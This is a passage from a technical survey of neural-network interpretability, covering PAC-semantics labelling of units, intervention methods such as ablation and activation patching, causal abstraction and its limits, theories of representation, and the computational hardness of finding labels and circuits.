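The method is efficient only if the search for proofs is efficient. Juba therefore limits the search to proofs of a restricted form, and filling in visible values must never turn a permitted proof into a forbidden one. One suitable family uses resolution, a rule that takes "A or x" and "B or not x" and concludes "A or B". If the proof derives each intermediate result again every time it uses it, and holds at most s statements in memory at a time, the search takes time proportional to n²⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾ for n variables, which is n² for two statements and n⁴ for three. The unstated facts must also be checkable from the visible values by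 simple evaluation, so if the examples hide everything relevant, the algorithm will reject even a true query.

For a network, the variables could include both units and concepts. Researchers can read every unit on every input, so the unobserved values would be the concept labels for inputs that annotators haven't labeled.

Rader and colleagues built the first implementation and tested it on linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value of a quantity under several constraints. It was much faster than a program that first learned the constraints explicitly. With noisy data it still found approximate solutions, while the explicit learner often found no model. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (Mocanu, Belle and Juba, 2023) extended the method to queries about what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

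### Getting the rules back

A person who wants to know why the algorithm accepted a query gets only a separate proof for each example. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, considers this a drawback for human oversight and gives a method that recovers the rules. The method works backwards from the query through statements that would help prove it, and adds each one that no example contradicts to the known rules. It produces one proof, with a list of learned premises that are jointly (1−ε)-valid with high probability.

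Requiring a learner to state explicit rules can make it miss some conclusions. Suppose p implies r and q implies r, r is always hidden, and half of the examples show p to be true while the other half show q to be true. Neither p nor q is reliably true, so a learner that can only add single facts has nothing to add. The implicit method accepts r because it can prove r in every example.

Trusting a rule because no example contradicts it also requires that counterexamples have a fair chance of being observed. Ge and Juba (2026) study this requirement in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* for rules about all the objects in a scene, such as "every squirrel is grey". This rule is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of scenes contain no squirrel of another colour, which doesn't mean that 90% of squirrels are grey. If the observer never sees the squirrels that aren't grey, a forest where the rule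 always holds can produce the same data as one where it often fails.

Ge and Juba therefore assume that whenever a rule is false in a scene, the example reveals a counterexample with probability at least η. By the 3/n rule, 60 fully visible examples without a counterexample support 0.95-validity, but if η is 0.1, the same support requires 600 examples. For whole proofs, the number of examples can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of basic statements, though more slowly than an exponential.

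### Relations in text

*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) proposes a way to bring this kind of reasoning to language models. These models produce fluent text, but Valiant sees no comparably principled reason to trust its content. He plans to rewrite the training text so that it states explicitly who did what to whom, which should make rules like those in *Robust logics* easier to learn.

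Suppose that in a text, Bob insulted Joe and Sue likes Joe. Existing language-analysis programs would identify these relations and attach extra tokens to each name. "Insulted" becomes two tokens, one for the insulter and one for the person insulted, and "likes" splits the same way. Bob's block then contains "insulter", Sue's contains "liker", and Joe's contains both "insulted" and "liked". One rule might be that if x insulted someone whom z likes, z takes revenge on x. In the new encoding, its condition is an AND of four facts: one block contains "insulter", another contains "liker", and a third contains both "insulted" and "liked". Since the people can be anywhere in the text, the full condition is an OR of many such ANDs. Valiant showed in 1984 that formulas of this type are learnable when the number of facts in each AND is fixed.

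The new result, Proposition 1, is that every rule in a core class has such a formula, and that the formula predicts correctly on scenes where no relation occurs more than once. Ordinary text often repeats relations. If Joan also likes Bill, her block contains "liker" too, and the formula wrongly predicts that she will take revenge on Bob. Valiant replies that a trained model would learn a different function, which tests on real text have shown to avoid this mistake, and that a system could decline to make predictions near repeated relations. But the first reply depends on test results, so the proposition alone gives little assurance about ordinary text.

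The number of ANDs could also be enormous. With 1,000 positions and four facts, the worst case is on the order of 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Valiant hopes that related words are usually close together. If they are within 20 positions of each other, the number drops to about 160,000.

For chaining, he uses the same arithmetic as the union bound, so rules learned to 90% accuracy might support a conclusion at about 80%. This assumes that the rules stay accurate as the reasoning proceeds. Each step adds an inferred relation to the scene, so the next rule is applied to scenes that may differ from the ones it was learned from. In the penguin example, the rule about birds was accurate on birds in general but useless on the inputs it received from the first step.

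Valiant calls the system a heuristic version of his logic and says that it needs experiments. The model would output the relation tokens, so the next call could use them. Current models lose such information between calls. Valiant describes chaining several rules within a single call as more speculative. The nearest evidence is an earlier laptop-scale study that did not use the new encoding. In that study, chaining learned rules improved the prediction of missing words. The hoped-for energy savings depend on whether a simpler network can learn from the rewritten text. The programs that rewrite the text also become feature detectors for everything above them. If they link "he" to the wrong man, the model receives a scene in which that man gave the insult.

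## Whether the network uses the unit as its label says

A unit can match its label on every input and still have no effect on what the network does. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a copy of an English language model with one extra neuron, whose value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. If firing means a value above zero, the label "feminine subject" has perfect precision and recall for this neuron. But the neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

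Morcos and Leavitt complain that researchers often assume, without checking, that a property of a single neuron matters to the network's behaviour. Checking requires changing the unit's value and seeing what happens to the output, because a unit that affects the output and one that doesn't can have the same values on every input.

### Switching off, setting and swapping

Suppose the network at the park gate predicts whether anyone will use the dogs' water bowl, and the dog unit is one of several units that feed into this prediction.

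The simplest intervention is to switch the unit off. The experimenter runs the network on a scene with a Labrador, sets the unit's value to zero and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the prediction changes from "yes" to "no", it depended on the unit in that scene. If the prediction doesn't change, the unit may be irrelevant, or another unit may have the same effect. For example, if either of two identical dog units is enough for a "yes", the prediction changes only when both are switched off.

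The experimenter can also set the unit to a chosen value, for example by making it fire when the path is empty. This tests whether the unit's firing is enough to change the output. Doing this to push a language model towards a topic is called steering.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a unit's value with the value it had on another input. The experimenter first runs the network on a source scene, such as one with a labrador, and records the dog unit's value. She then runs the network on a base scene, such as an empty path, but sets the unit to the recorded value. If dogs affect the prediction through this unit, the network's prediction should be what it would be if there were a dog on the path.

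The success rate of swaps fits easily into PAC semantics. If the base and the source are drawn independently from D, 738 pairs are enough to estimate, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence, the probability that a swap produces the expected output. But the label "dog" does not imply any particular output, so the tester has to add a hypothesis about what the network does with dogs. A failed swap can then count against either the label or the hypothesis.

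### Removing units from image networks

Bau and colleagues switched off units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network, a layer of 512 units, and measured how well the network could still distinguish each kind of scene from all the others. The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy for ski resorts were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced the balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results of removing more units.

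| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| (Guessing) | 50 | 0.27 |

The network therefore relies on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts, and these units matter little for most other scenes. The same pattern held across all 365 kinds of scene. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured the drop in accuracy on different ones, so the choice of units did not inflate these results.

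This meets part of Freiesleben's demand that removing a unit should remove the concept's role in prediction, but it doesn't show that the network uses the snow unit as a snow detector. If the unit responded to any large white area, removing it might impair the recognition of ski resorts just as much. To distinguish the two labels, one could swap in the unit's value from a photograph of a white wall and check whether it helps the network recognise a ski resort as much as a value from a snowy slope does.

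Networks that generate pictures give more direct evidence than a drop in accuracy does, because we can see whether the change in the picture matches the unit's label. These networks compute a unit's value before the picture, so a "tree unit" helps to draw trees rather than detect them. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that generates pictures of churches, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network drew the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Turning on 20 door units added doors to buildings, in a style that suited the place, but not to trees or the sky.

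A unit can closely match an object in the picture without having a large effect on whether the network generates that object. *GAN Dissection* (2018) therefore distinguishes tree units chosen for their average causal effect from those with the highest intersection over union (IoU) for trees.

### Testing descriptions of language-model neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues used both observation and intervention to test a set of neuron descriptions. Bills and colleagues had generated the descriptions with GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. About 1,700 of the descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of these.

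For the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired at them in a sentence. They also collected strings at which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the description. Average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.50 (the paper uses the two terms the other way round). A neuron described as "days of the week", for example, fired at "Wednesday" in one sentence but not at "Thursday" in another.

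Among these well-scored descriptions, those with higher simulation scores did not have better results. To explain this, Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only at "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five passages with strong activations and five random ones. If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the five random passages will include it about 0.5% of the time, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

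The intervention test used tasks that the model could do perfectly. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The experimenter then replaces the value of a "years" neuron with the value it has for the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If the model reads the year from this neuron, it should now answer "2001". The actual tasks involved numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time.

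Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4 had scored their descriptions, then swapped the values of the top few per cent together. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping the same number of random neurons. It worked better than random on tasks involving numbers, but choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked much better still. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

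The test may be too strict for some labels. A neuron that fires equally for every year has nearly the same value for 2000 as for 2023, so swapping the two values has little effect even if the network uses the neuron as a year detector. A fair test of the label "a year" would swap values between a year and some other word. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that a single neuron encodes *which* year it is. They also show that using these descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would often work no better than choosing at random.

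### Descriptions based on effects

A description of the inputs that activate a unit may not describe how the unit affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

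Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe a feature's effects on a language model's output. In its last step, the model multiplies its internal values by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The first way, VocabProj, applies this matrix to the feature's direction and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. It takes one matrix multiplication and no test text. The second, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Another language model then turns each list into a description.

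They compared these methods with the usual one, which describes a feature based on the inputs that activate it most. The comparison covered about 12,000 neurons and sparse autoencoder features from four models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, each written while the experimenters amplified a different feature, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

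The usual method was better at describing inputs, and the new ones were better at describing effects, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Choosing the best of several input-based descriptions by simulation score did not close the gap on effects. Combining all three methods usually gave the best results on both tests. For the language model Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

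The input test is easy to pass. The label "flamingo" would pass it in the flamingo example, despite its very low precision. The output test is harder because guessing succeeds only one time in three. But it uses amplified values that the feature may never have on ordinary text. A good result therefore supports the claim that the model will write about war if someone turns this feature up, which is what people who steer models need to know. At its normal values, the feature's effect could be much weaker, or different.

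The output descriptions also helped find inputs for "dead" features, which had never fired on the available text. A claim about such a feature's effects can be true even though no label for it has a defined precision.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also test the labels of several units together by asking whether the network as a whole carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this question precise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with an example, simplified here.

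The task is to look at two pairs of symbols and answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for x₃ and x₄, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. The network has four hidden units in its first layer:

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

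Its later layers answer "yes" if H₁ + H₂ = H₃ + H₄.

H₁ and H₂ together determine B₁, although no single unit in this network computes it. Both are 0 if the first pair matches, and exactly one is 1 if it differs. We can therefore map (H₁, H₂) to B₁ and (H₃, H₄) to B₂.

To test this mapping, take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base. Its first pair matches and its second differs, so the answer is "no". Take (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, whose first pair differs. Swapping the source's values of H₁ and H₂ into the base makes both totals 1, so the network answers "yes". In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ from 1 to 0, which now equals B₂, so the answer is also "yes". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way for every permitted intervention. Geiger and colleagues write this as

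τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not determine where in the network each variable is. Constructive causal abstraction also requires each variable to have its own block of units, as in the example.

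Trained networks rarely divide so neatly into blocks of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for this task found no suitable blocks, but did find the algorithm after rotating the layer's values. Directions, rather than blocks of neurons, played the role of B₁ and B₂. The method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation so that swaps along the chosen directions produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The share of swaps that do so is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

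### When any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping to be a rotation, which is a restrictive kind. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The theorem allows any reversible mapping, however complicated. It assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer maps different inputs to different states, that for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

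This is roughly because a layer's state then identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from that state. After a swap, the mapping has to turn the mixed values back into a network state. Most such mixtures do not come from any real input, so the mapping can send them to whatever state produces the answer the algorithm requires.

Such mappings also turned up in experiments. On a task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", interchange intervention accuracy with a flexible mapping was close to perfect even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs, flexible mappings achieved more than 80% on an untrained network. However, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first symbol and then computes the answer. Sutter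 and colleagues attribute this to a mapping that was still not powerful enough.

The mappings also worked on test sentences that had not been used to find them, which counts against overfitting as the explanation. They failed when the test sentences contained only new names. In PAC terms, the successful test supports a claim about the network and the mapping together, on sentences with familiar names. It doesn't show how much the network contributes, though running the same search on a network with random weights gives some indication.

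Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets someone control the network's output. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces match in the same way. If she uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, she should also be able to judge pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. In a network, the states that represent "same" would need to apply to arrows too, which is more likely if the network normally uses those states.

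The sentence-completion experiment also provides the best argument for preferring rotations. The accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Allowing only rotations would miss information that some networks store in ways no rotation reveals.

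Rotations and other linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, the extra gender neuron shows how. Suppose that the model also has a direction for grammatical number, and writes "are" when its value is positive and "is" when it is negative. Two sentences about a single man and a single woman might have these values:

| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (base) | −1 | −0.5 | is |
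| Woman (source) | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Man, after the swap | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The swap is along a direction halfway between the two columns. The source is further along this direction because of its gender, and matching it moves the base by 1 in both columns. The model ignores the gender neuron and would write "is" for both sentences without the swap. The swap changes the verb to "are", as if the model made verbs plural after feminine subjects. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this kind of direction a parasite feature. They report that distributed alignment search found such features with linear mappings in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

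### States that no input produces

After the swap, the sentence has a gender value of 0, which no real sentence in this example has. This is a general risk of interventions. Switching a unit off can give it a value it never normally has, and amplifying it usually does. Even if a swapped value comes from a real input, its combination with the other units' values may be new.

In the four-unit network, for example, we can use (0, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and swap only H₁. The first pair differs in both inputs, so if H₁ represented "the first pair differs", the swap should change nothing. But H₁ goes from 0 to 1 while H₂ stays at 1, and these two units never fire together on real inputs. Their total is now 2, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

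Now suppose that the later layers treat any total above 1 as 1. The new network has the same first-layer hidden values and gives the same answers as the old one on all sixteen inputs, so no choice of D can distinguish them. But swapping H₁ no longer changes the new network's answer. This intervention distinguishes the networks because it tests how they would respond to states outside D.

An experimenter who wants to know how the network works on D should therefore set units to values that real inputs produce, and change units together if they normally change together. Someone who plans to steer the network needs to test the states that steering will create, even if D never produces them.

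### When a unit is wrong

Interventions can show that a network uses the dog unit, but they don't settle whether the unit makes a mistake when it fires in response to a goat on a lead. It does if its label is "dog", but not if its label is "a furry, four-legged animal on a lead", and PAC semantics doesn't determine which label is correct. If there is always a label that exactly matches when the unit fires, it is unclear why anyone should say that the unit is ever wrong. Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem, because one can always replace "dog" with "dog, or goat on a lead, or cat on a lead".

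Informational theories of content start from what a state indicates, as smoke indicates fire. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes this kind of information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event or object. On this definition, information is always true. The dog unit's firing carries the information that the fur, leg and lead detectors are on, and that is still true when the input is a goat. A weaker version of the theory says that firing carries information about anything it makes more likely. The dog unit's firing then carries information about dogs, but also about owners, leads and the water bowl, so the theory still doesn't select one label or explain what would count as a mistake.

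Teleological theories add that a representation is about what it has the function of representing, and that it can fail at this function. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a freezing room misrepresents the temperature, but a warm rock in the same room doesn't misrepresent anything, because it has no such function. The thermometer's function comes from the people who make and read it. Nobody designed the dog unit, but training could give it a function, much as natural selection gives traits functions. If training kept the unit's connection to the output because its firing correlated with dogs, which use the water bowl, then its function is to indicate dogs, and firing at a goat is an error.

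Under Valiant's PAC semantics, "goat" can become a better label than "dog" when the system moves from the gate to the farm. If function instead comes from training at the gate, the unit still represents dogs at the farm and is wrong nine times out of ten when it fires. An identical unit whose weights arose by chance would have no function and so could not be wrong, though every PAC claim about it would be the same. The training history can also leave the function unclear, because "dog" and "animal that drinks from the bowl" might explain equally well why training at the gate kept the connection.

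In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for part of a system to represent a property in a particular task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. She and her co-authors restate these conditions in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The neuron for feminine subjects meets the first condition but not the second. The dog unit meets the first two if its firing raises the probability that a dog is present and the network uses this to predict who will drink from the bowl. It meets the third only if something makes the presence of a dog the standard for whether its firing is correct.

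*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third condition. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so a test for whether something is a representation need not include the possibility of error. It also argues that a general account should not make representation relative to a task. That objection has less force against PAC semantics, whose claims are relative anyway.

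Geiger and colleagues discuss how to choose a label when a network almost carries out the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, but treats one unequal pair as equal and so gives a wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network perfectly. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it is more useful for predicting new cases. It may also be the standard that the network approaches, if further training tends to remove the error. On this view, a network can misrepresent something only if we are sometimes willing to prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one.

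PAC learning gives a reason to distrust exceptions added to fit a sample, as in "dog, or the goat with the red collar", because choosing from more possible labels requires a larger sample. But this doesn't rule out "a furry, four-legged animal on a lead", which is short, exact and likely to hold on new inputs. The reason to count the goat as an error has to come from what the network uses the unit for, or from what people want it to indicate.

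In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are central to how people explain one another. Examples are believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or assigning a probability to its being hot. The main challenge he sets is "thought logging", building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. He assesses current methods, including sparse autoencoders, alongside psychosemantics, the philosophical study of what gives mental states their content.

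If a language model's unit is accurately labelled "dog", its firing shows that the text involves dogs, but not which proposition the model represents or whether the model believes it. The unit might fire equally for "there is a dog at the gate", "there is no dog at the gate" and "I wish I had a dog".

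## What limited computation can settle

A researcher can know every weight in a network and still be unable to answer a simple question about one of its units, because some questions take too many steps to compute. The number of steps depends on whether the researcher wants to check a proposed label on inputs from D, check it on every possible input, or find the best label.

### Checking a label on D

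Checking a proposed label on D takes little computation, as the sample sizes calculated earlier show, unless the unit seldom fires or the concept is hard to judge.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines neuron 162 in the image network ResNet-18. The pictures that most activated the neuron suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". A separate check found an activation rate of 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards, so the beard label is probably wrong.

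A tester can check the probability quickly only by accepting a margin of error. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that distinguishes a probability of at least δ from one below δ − γ. It uses 2 ln 3/γ² random inputs and gives the right answer at least two times in three. Telling 0.90 from 0.80 takes 220 inputs, and repeating the test and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable. But without a margin, a single input out of 2⁷⁸⁴ can decide whether the probability is at least 0.90. In such cases, every known method has to do something like count all the inputs, even when D is as simple as a series of coin tosses.

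### Checking every possible input

Someone who expects users to hunt for exceptions may want a claim that holds on every input in X. For one threshold unit with on/off detectors, checking such a claim can take a single addition. For example, to check that the lead detector is on whenever the dog unit fires, we turn the lead detector off and the other two on. This gives the highest sum possible with the lead detector off. The sum is 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the dog unit can't fire unless the lead detector is on.

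This shortcut fails once there is a layer of units in between, because such a network can contain a hard logical puzzle. In the satisfiability problem, the puzzle is a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. It is easy to check a proposed choice, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast for every formula. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for satisfiability. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

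Any formula of this kind can be turned into threshold units:

1. Give each variable a detector.
2. Give each bracket a hidden unit, with weight 1 on its plain variables and −1 on those with "not". The threshold is 1 minus the number of "nots". The unit for the first bracket fires when a + b − c ≥ 0, which fails only if a and b are off and c is on.
3. Add a top unit with weight 1 on every bracket unit and a threshold equal to the number of brackets, so that it fires only if all the brackets are true.
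4. Add a lead detector with no connections to the other units.

The claim "whenever the top unit fires, the lead detector is on" holds on every input only if no choice of values satisfies the formula, because any input that fires the top unit still fires it with the lead detector turned off. A fast way of checking such claims for all networks would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. ReLU units can express the same formulas. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) builds the necessary logic gates from ReLU units, such as a NOT with weight −1 and bias 1.

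A single input can refute a universal claim, but a random sample may never include it. Suppose the formula has 50 variables and exactly one solution, and all inputs are equally likely. The top unit then fires on about one in 10¹⁵ inputs. This exception hardly affects the claim's validity on D, but anyone who knows the solution can make the unit fire at will.

Verifiers are programs that try to prove claims about every input in a given set. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard in general, though verifiers have become much better at it in recent years. Many of them calculate a range for each unit from the ranges of the units below. Suppose two hidden units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other and fires if the difference is above 0.6. The difference is always zero, so the third unit never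 fires. But a simple calculation that treats the two units separately gives the difference a range of −1 to 1, so it can't rule out that the third unit fires.

The verifier can then split the problem into pieces, a strategy called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this strategy as common to the leading complete verifiers. Whether x is at most 0.5 or at least 0.5, the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the unit never fires. In bad cases, each further split can double the number of pieces.

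Even a perfect verifier could not check the label "dog" on every possible photograph, because it would need a mathematical description of which combinations of pixels show a dog, and nobody can write one.

### Searching for the best label

If the candidate labels form a list, a program can score them all. Scoring 1,000 labels on 2,120 inputs takes about two million comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. Broden's 1,197 concepts can form about 285 million ANDs of three concepts, which a program can still score. But they can form more than 10²⁴ ANDs of ten, too many for any program to try.

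A better method exists if some label fits the unit perfectly. The label can then be an OR of short ANDs, such as "dog and lead, or cat and lead", the kind of formula Valiant uses for relational rules. The learner can find such a label by elimination, deleting each AND that is true of any input where the unit is inactive, as in Juba's search for a car fault. With 100 concepts, each present or absent, it starts from 20,000 ANDs of one or two conditions.

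The resulting formula may be very long. To shorten it, the learner can repeatedly pick the AND that covers the most firing inputs not yet covered. If five ANDs can cover 1,000 firing inputs, this procedure needs at most about 40.

Elimination requires a formula that fits the unit perfectly. If fog makes the unit miss one dog on a lead, the learner deletes "dog and lead", no matter how many other scenes support it. Real units seldom match a human concept exactly, so a labeller usually wants the formula with the fewest errors.

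Finding the single AND with the fewest errors is NP-hard if the AND can have any number of conditions. To see why, suppose that nearly every scene contains all of 100 concepts. The unit is silent on some scenes that lack exactly two of them, such as "bench" and "fountain", and each of these scenes occurs many times. For each concept, the unit also fires on one scene that lacks only that concept.

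An AND is right about a silent scene only if it includes at least one of the two missing concepts. But every concept it includes causes one error, on the firing scene that lacks it. The best AND therefore uses the smallest set of concepts that includes at least one from every missing pair. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

Learning theorists believe that even finding an AND that fits nearly as well as the best one is computationally hard in general. If the AND is limited to three conditions, a program can try every combination, even if none fits perfectly. This limit is often reasonable because people can't do much with a label of forty conditions.

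### The few inputs that fix an output

Instead of describing a unit in general, one can ask which detector values made it fire on a particular input x. Wäldchen and colleagues study this question for any function Φ from d on/off inputs to yes or no. They keep the values of x on a set S of inputs and replace the others with coin tosses, which gives a random input y. The set S is δ-relevant if

Pr(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y matches x on S) ≥ δ

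When Φ is a unit that fires on x, this is a statement about recall. The concept is "the detectors in S have these values", and the unit must fire with probability at least δ when the concept is present. A smaller S gives a simpler explanation that applies to more inputs.

One of their examples is a function that answers yes if a string of eight bits contains three zeros in a row. For the input 01000010, fixing three neighbouring zeros guarantees a yes, and there are two ways to choose them. If δ is 0.75, fixing two zeros is enough. With the fourth and fifth bits fixed at zero, the answer is yes unless the third and sixth bits both come up 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

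For larger functions, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs is NP^PP-complete, for any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1. There are very many sets to try (the NP part), and checking even one exactly is a hard counting problem (the PP part). Sampling with a margin of error removes the counting problem, but the search remains hard.

The problem remains hard even if we accept a set somewhat larger than the smallest. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α above zero. Returning all d inputs already guarantees a factor of d, so this result rules out nearly every useful guarantee.

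The proof encodes a satisfiability problem in the function. For example, given a formula with 20 variables and δ = 0.9, it replaces each variable with an AND of eight copies, all of which are on in the given input. Fixing all eight copies makes the variable true, while setting them at random makes it false 255 times in 256. The proof then combines the whole formula, using OR, with an AND of just over a million extra inputs, which are also on.

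If the formula has a solution, fixing at most 160 copies sets the variables to that solution with probability at least 0.92, which keeps the output on. If the formula has no solution, a δ-relevant set must contain more than a million inputs. Even a very rough estimate of the size of the smallest δ-relevant set would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

It also matters that the random inputs are generated by coin tosses. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a faulty boat classifier that actually recognises water. If the random inputs come from photographs of boats, those that match the fixed boat pixels almost always contain water too, so the boat looks like the reason for the answer. Coin tosses break this correlation and show that the classifier relies on the water.

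### Finding circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's units, together with the connections among them, that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find circuits with various properties in ReLU networks, and the table shows their main results. "Hard" means at least as hard as an NP-hard problem or as such a problem with its yes and no answers swapped.

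| What one looks for | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the same output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A few units whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A few units that change the output when set to a given value | Hard | Hard |
| A few units whose values, copied from another input, produce that input's output | Hard | Hard |
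| A few units, at least one of which is in every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Whether the output survives removing any few units from a given group | Hard, but feasible if the group is small | Hard, but feasible if the group and the number of inputs are small |
| A sufficient circuit and one unit it can't lose | Feasible | Open |
| Units that fire on all of one list of inputs and none of another | Feasible | Open |

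The last row comes closest to labelling. If the inputs in one list show dogs and those in the other don't, a program can run the network on both lists and find the units that separate them.

Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard because it can require solving a hard puzzle, which is to find a group of a given size whose members all know one another. The puzzle can be written as a network with an input unit, a unit for each person, a unit for each pair of acquaintances, and an output unit. A pair's unit is active only if the units of both people are. If the output needs at least six active pair units, a 12-unit circuit that still fires must contain the input, the output, six pair units and four person units. Six pairs of acquaintances among four people means that all four know one another, so finding the circuit means finding such a group.

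A program can try every combination for a group of four, but the work grows so quickly with the size of the group that this becomes infeasible. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks with small weights, since the network in the puzzle always has four layers, one input, and weights of only 0 or 1. Looking only for a small circuit doesn't remove the difficulty either, because computer scientists believe that the exponent in the running time has to grow with the size of the circuit.

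Approximation is also hard for the first five searches in the table. Under standard conjectures, no fast method can guarantee a solution within a fixed number of units of the best, or one that is proportionally as close as we like. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally.

The feasible search for a sufficient circuit has a weaker goal, called quasi-minimality. The circuit must work and contain at least one unit it needs, but its other units may be superfluous. If a program removes the units one after another in some order, removing one of them must at some point break the circuit, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. Repeated halving finds such a unit in about ten tests for 1,000 units, and the circuit consists of that unit and those not yet removed.

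Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how weak this can be with a toy network of six components. From two bits x₁ and x₂, the components compute

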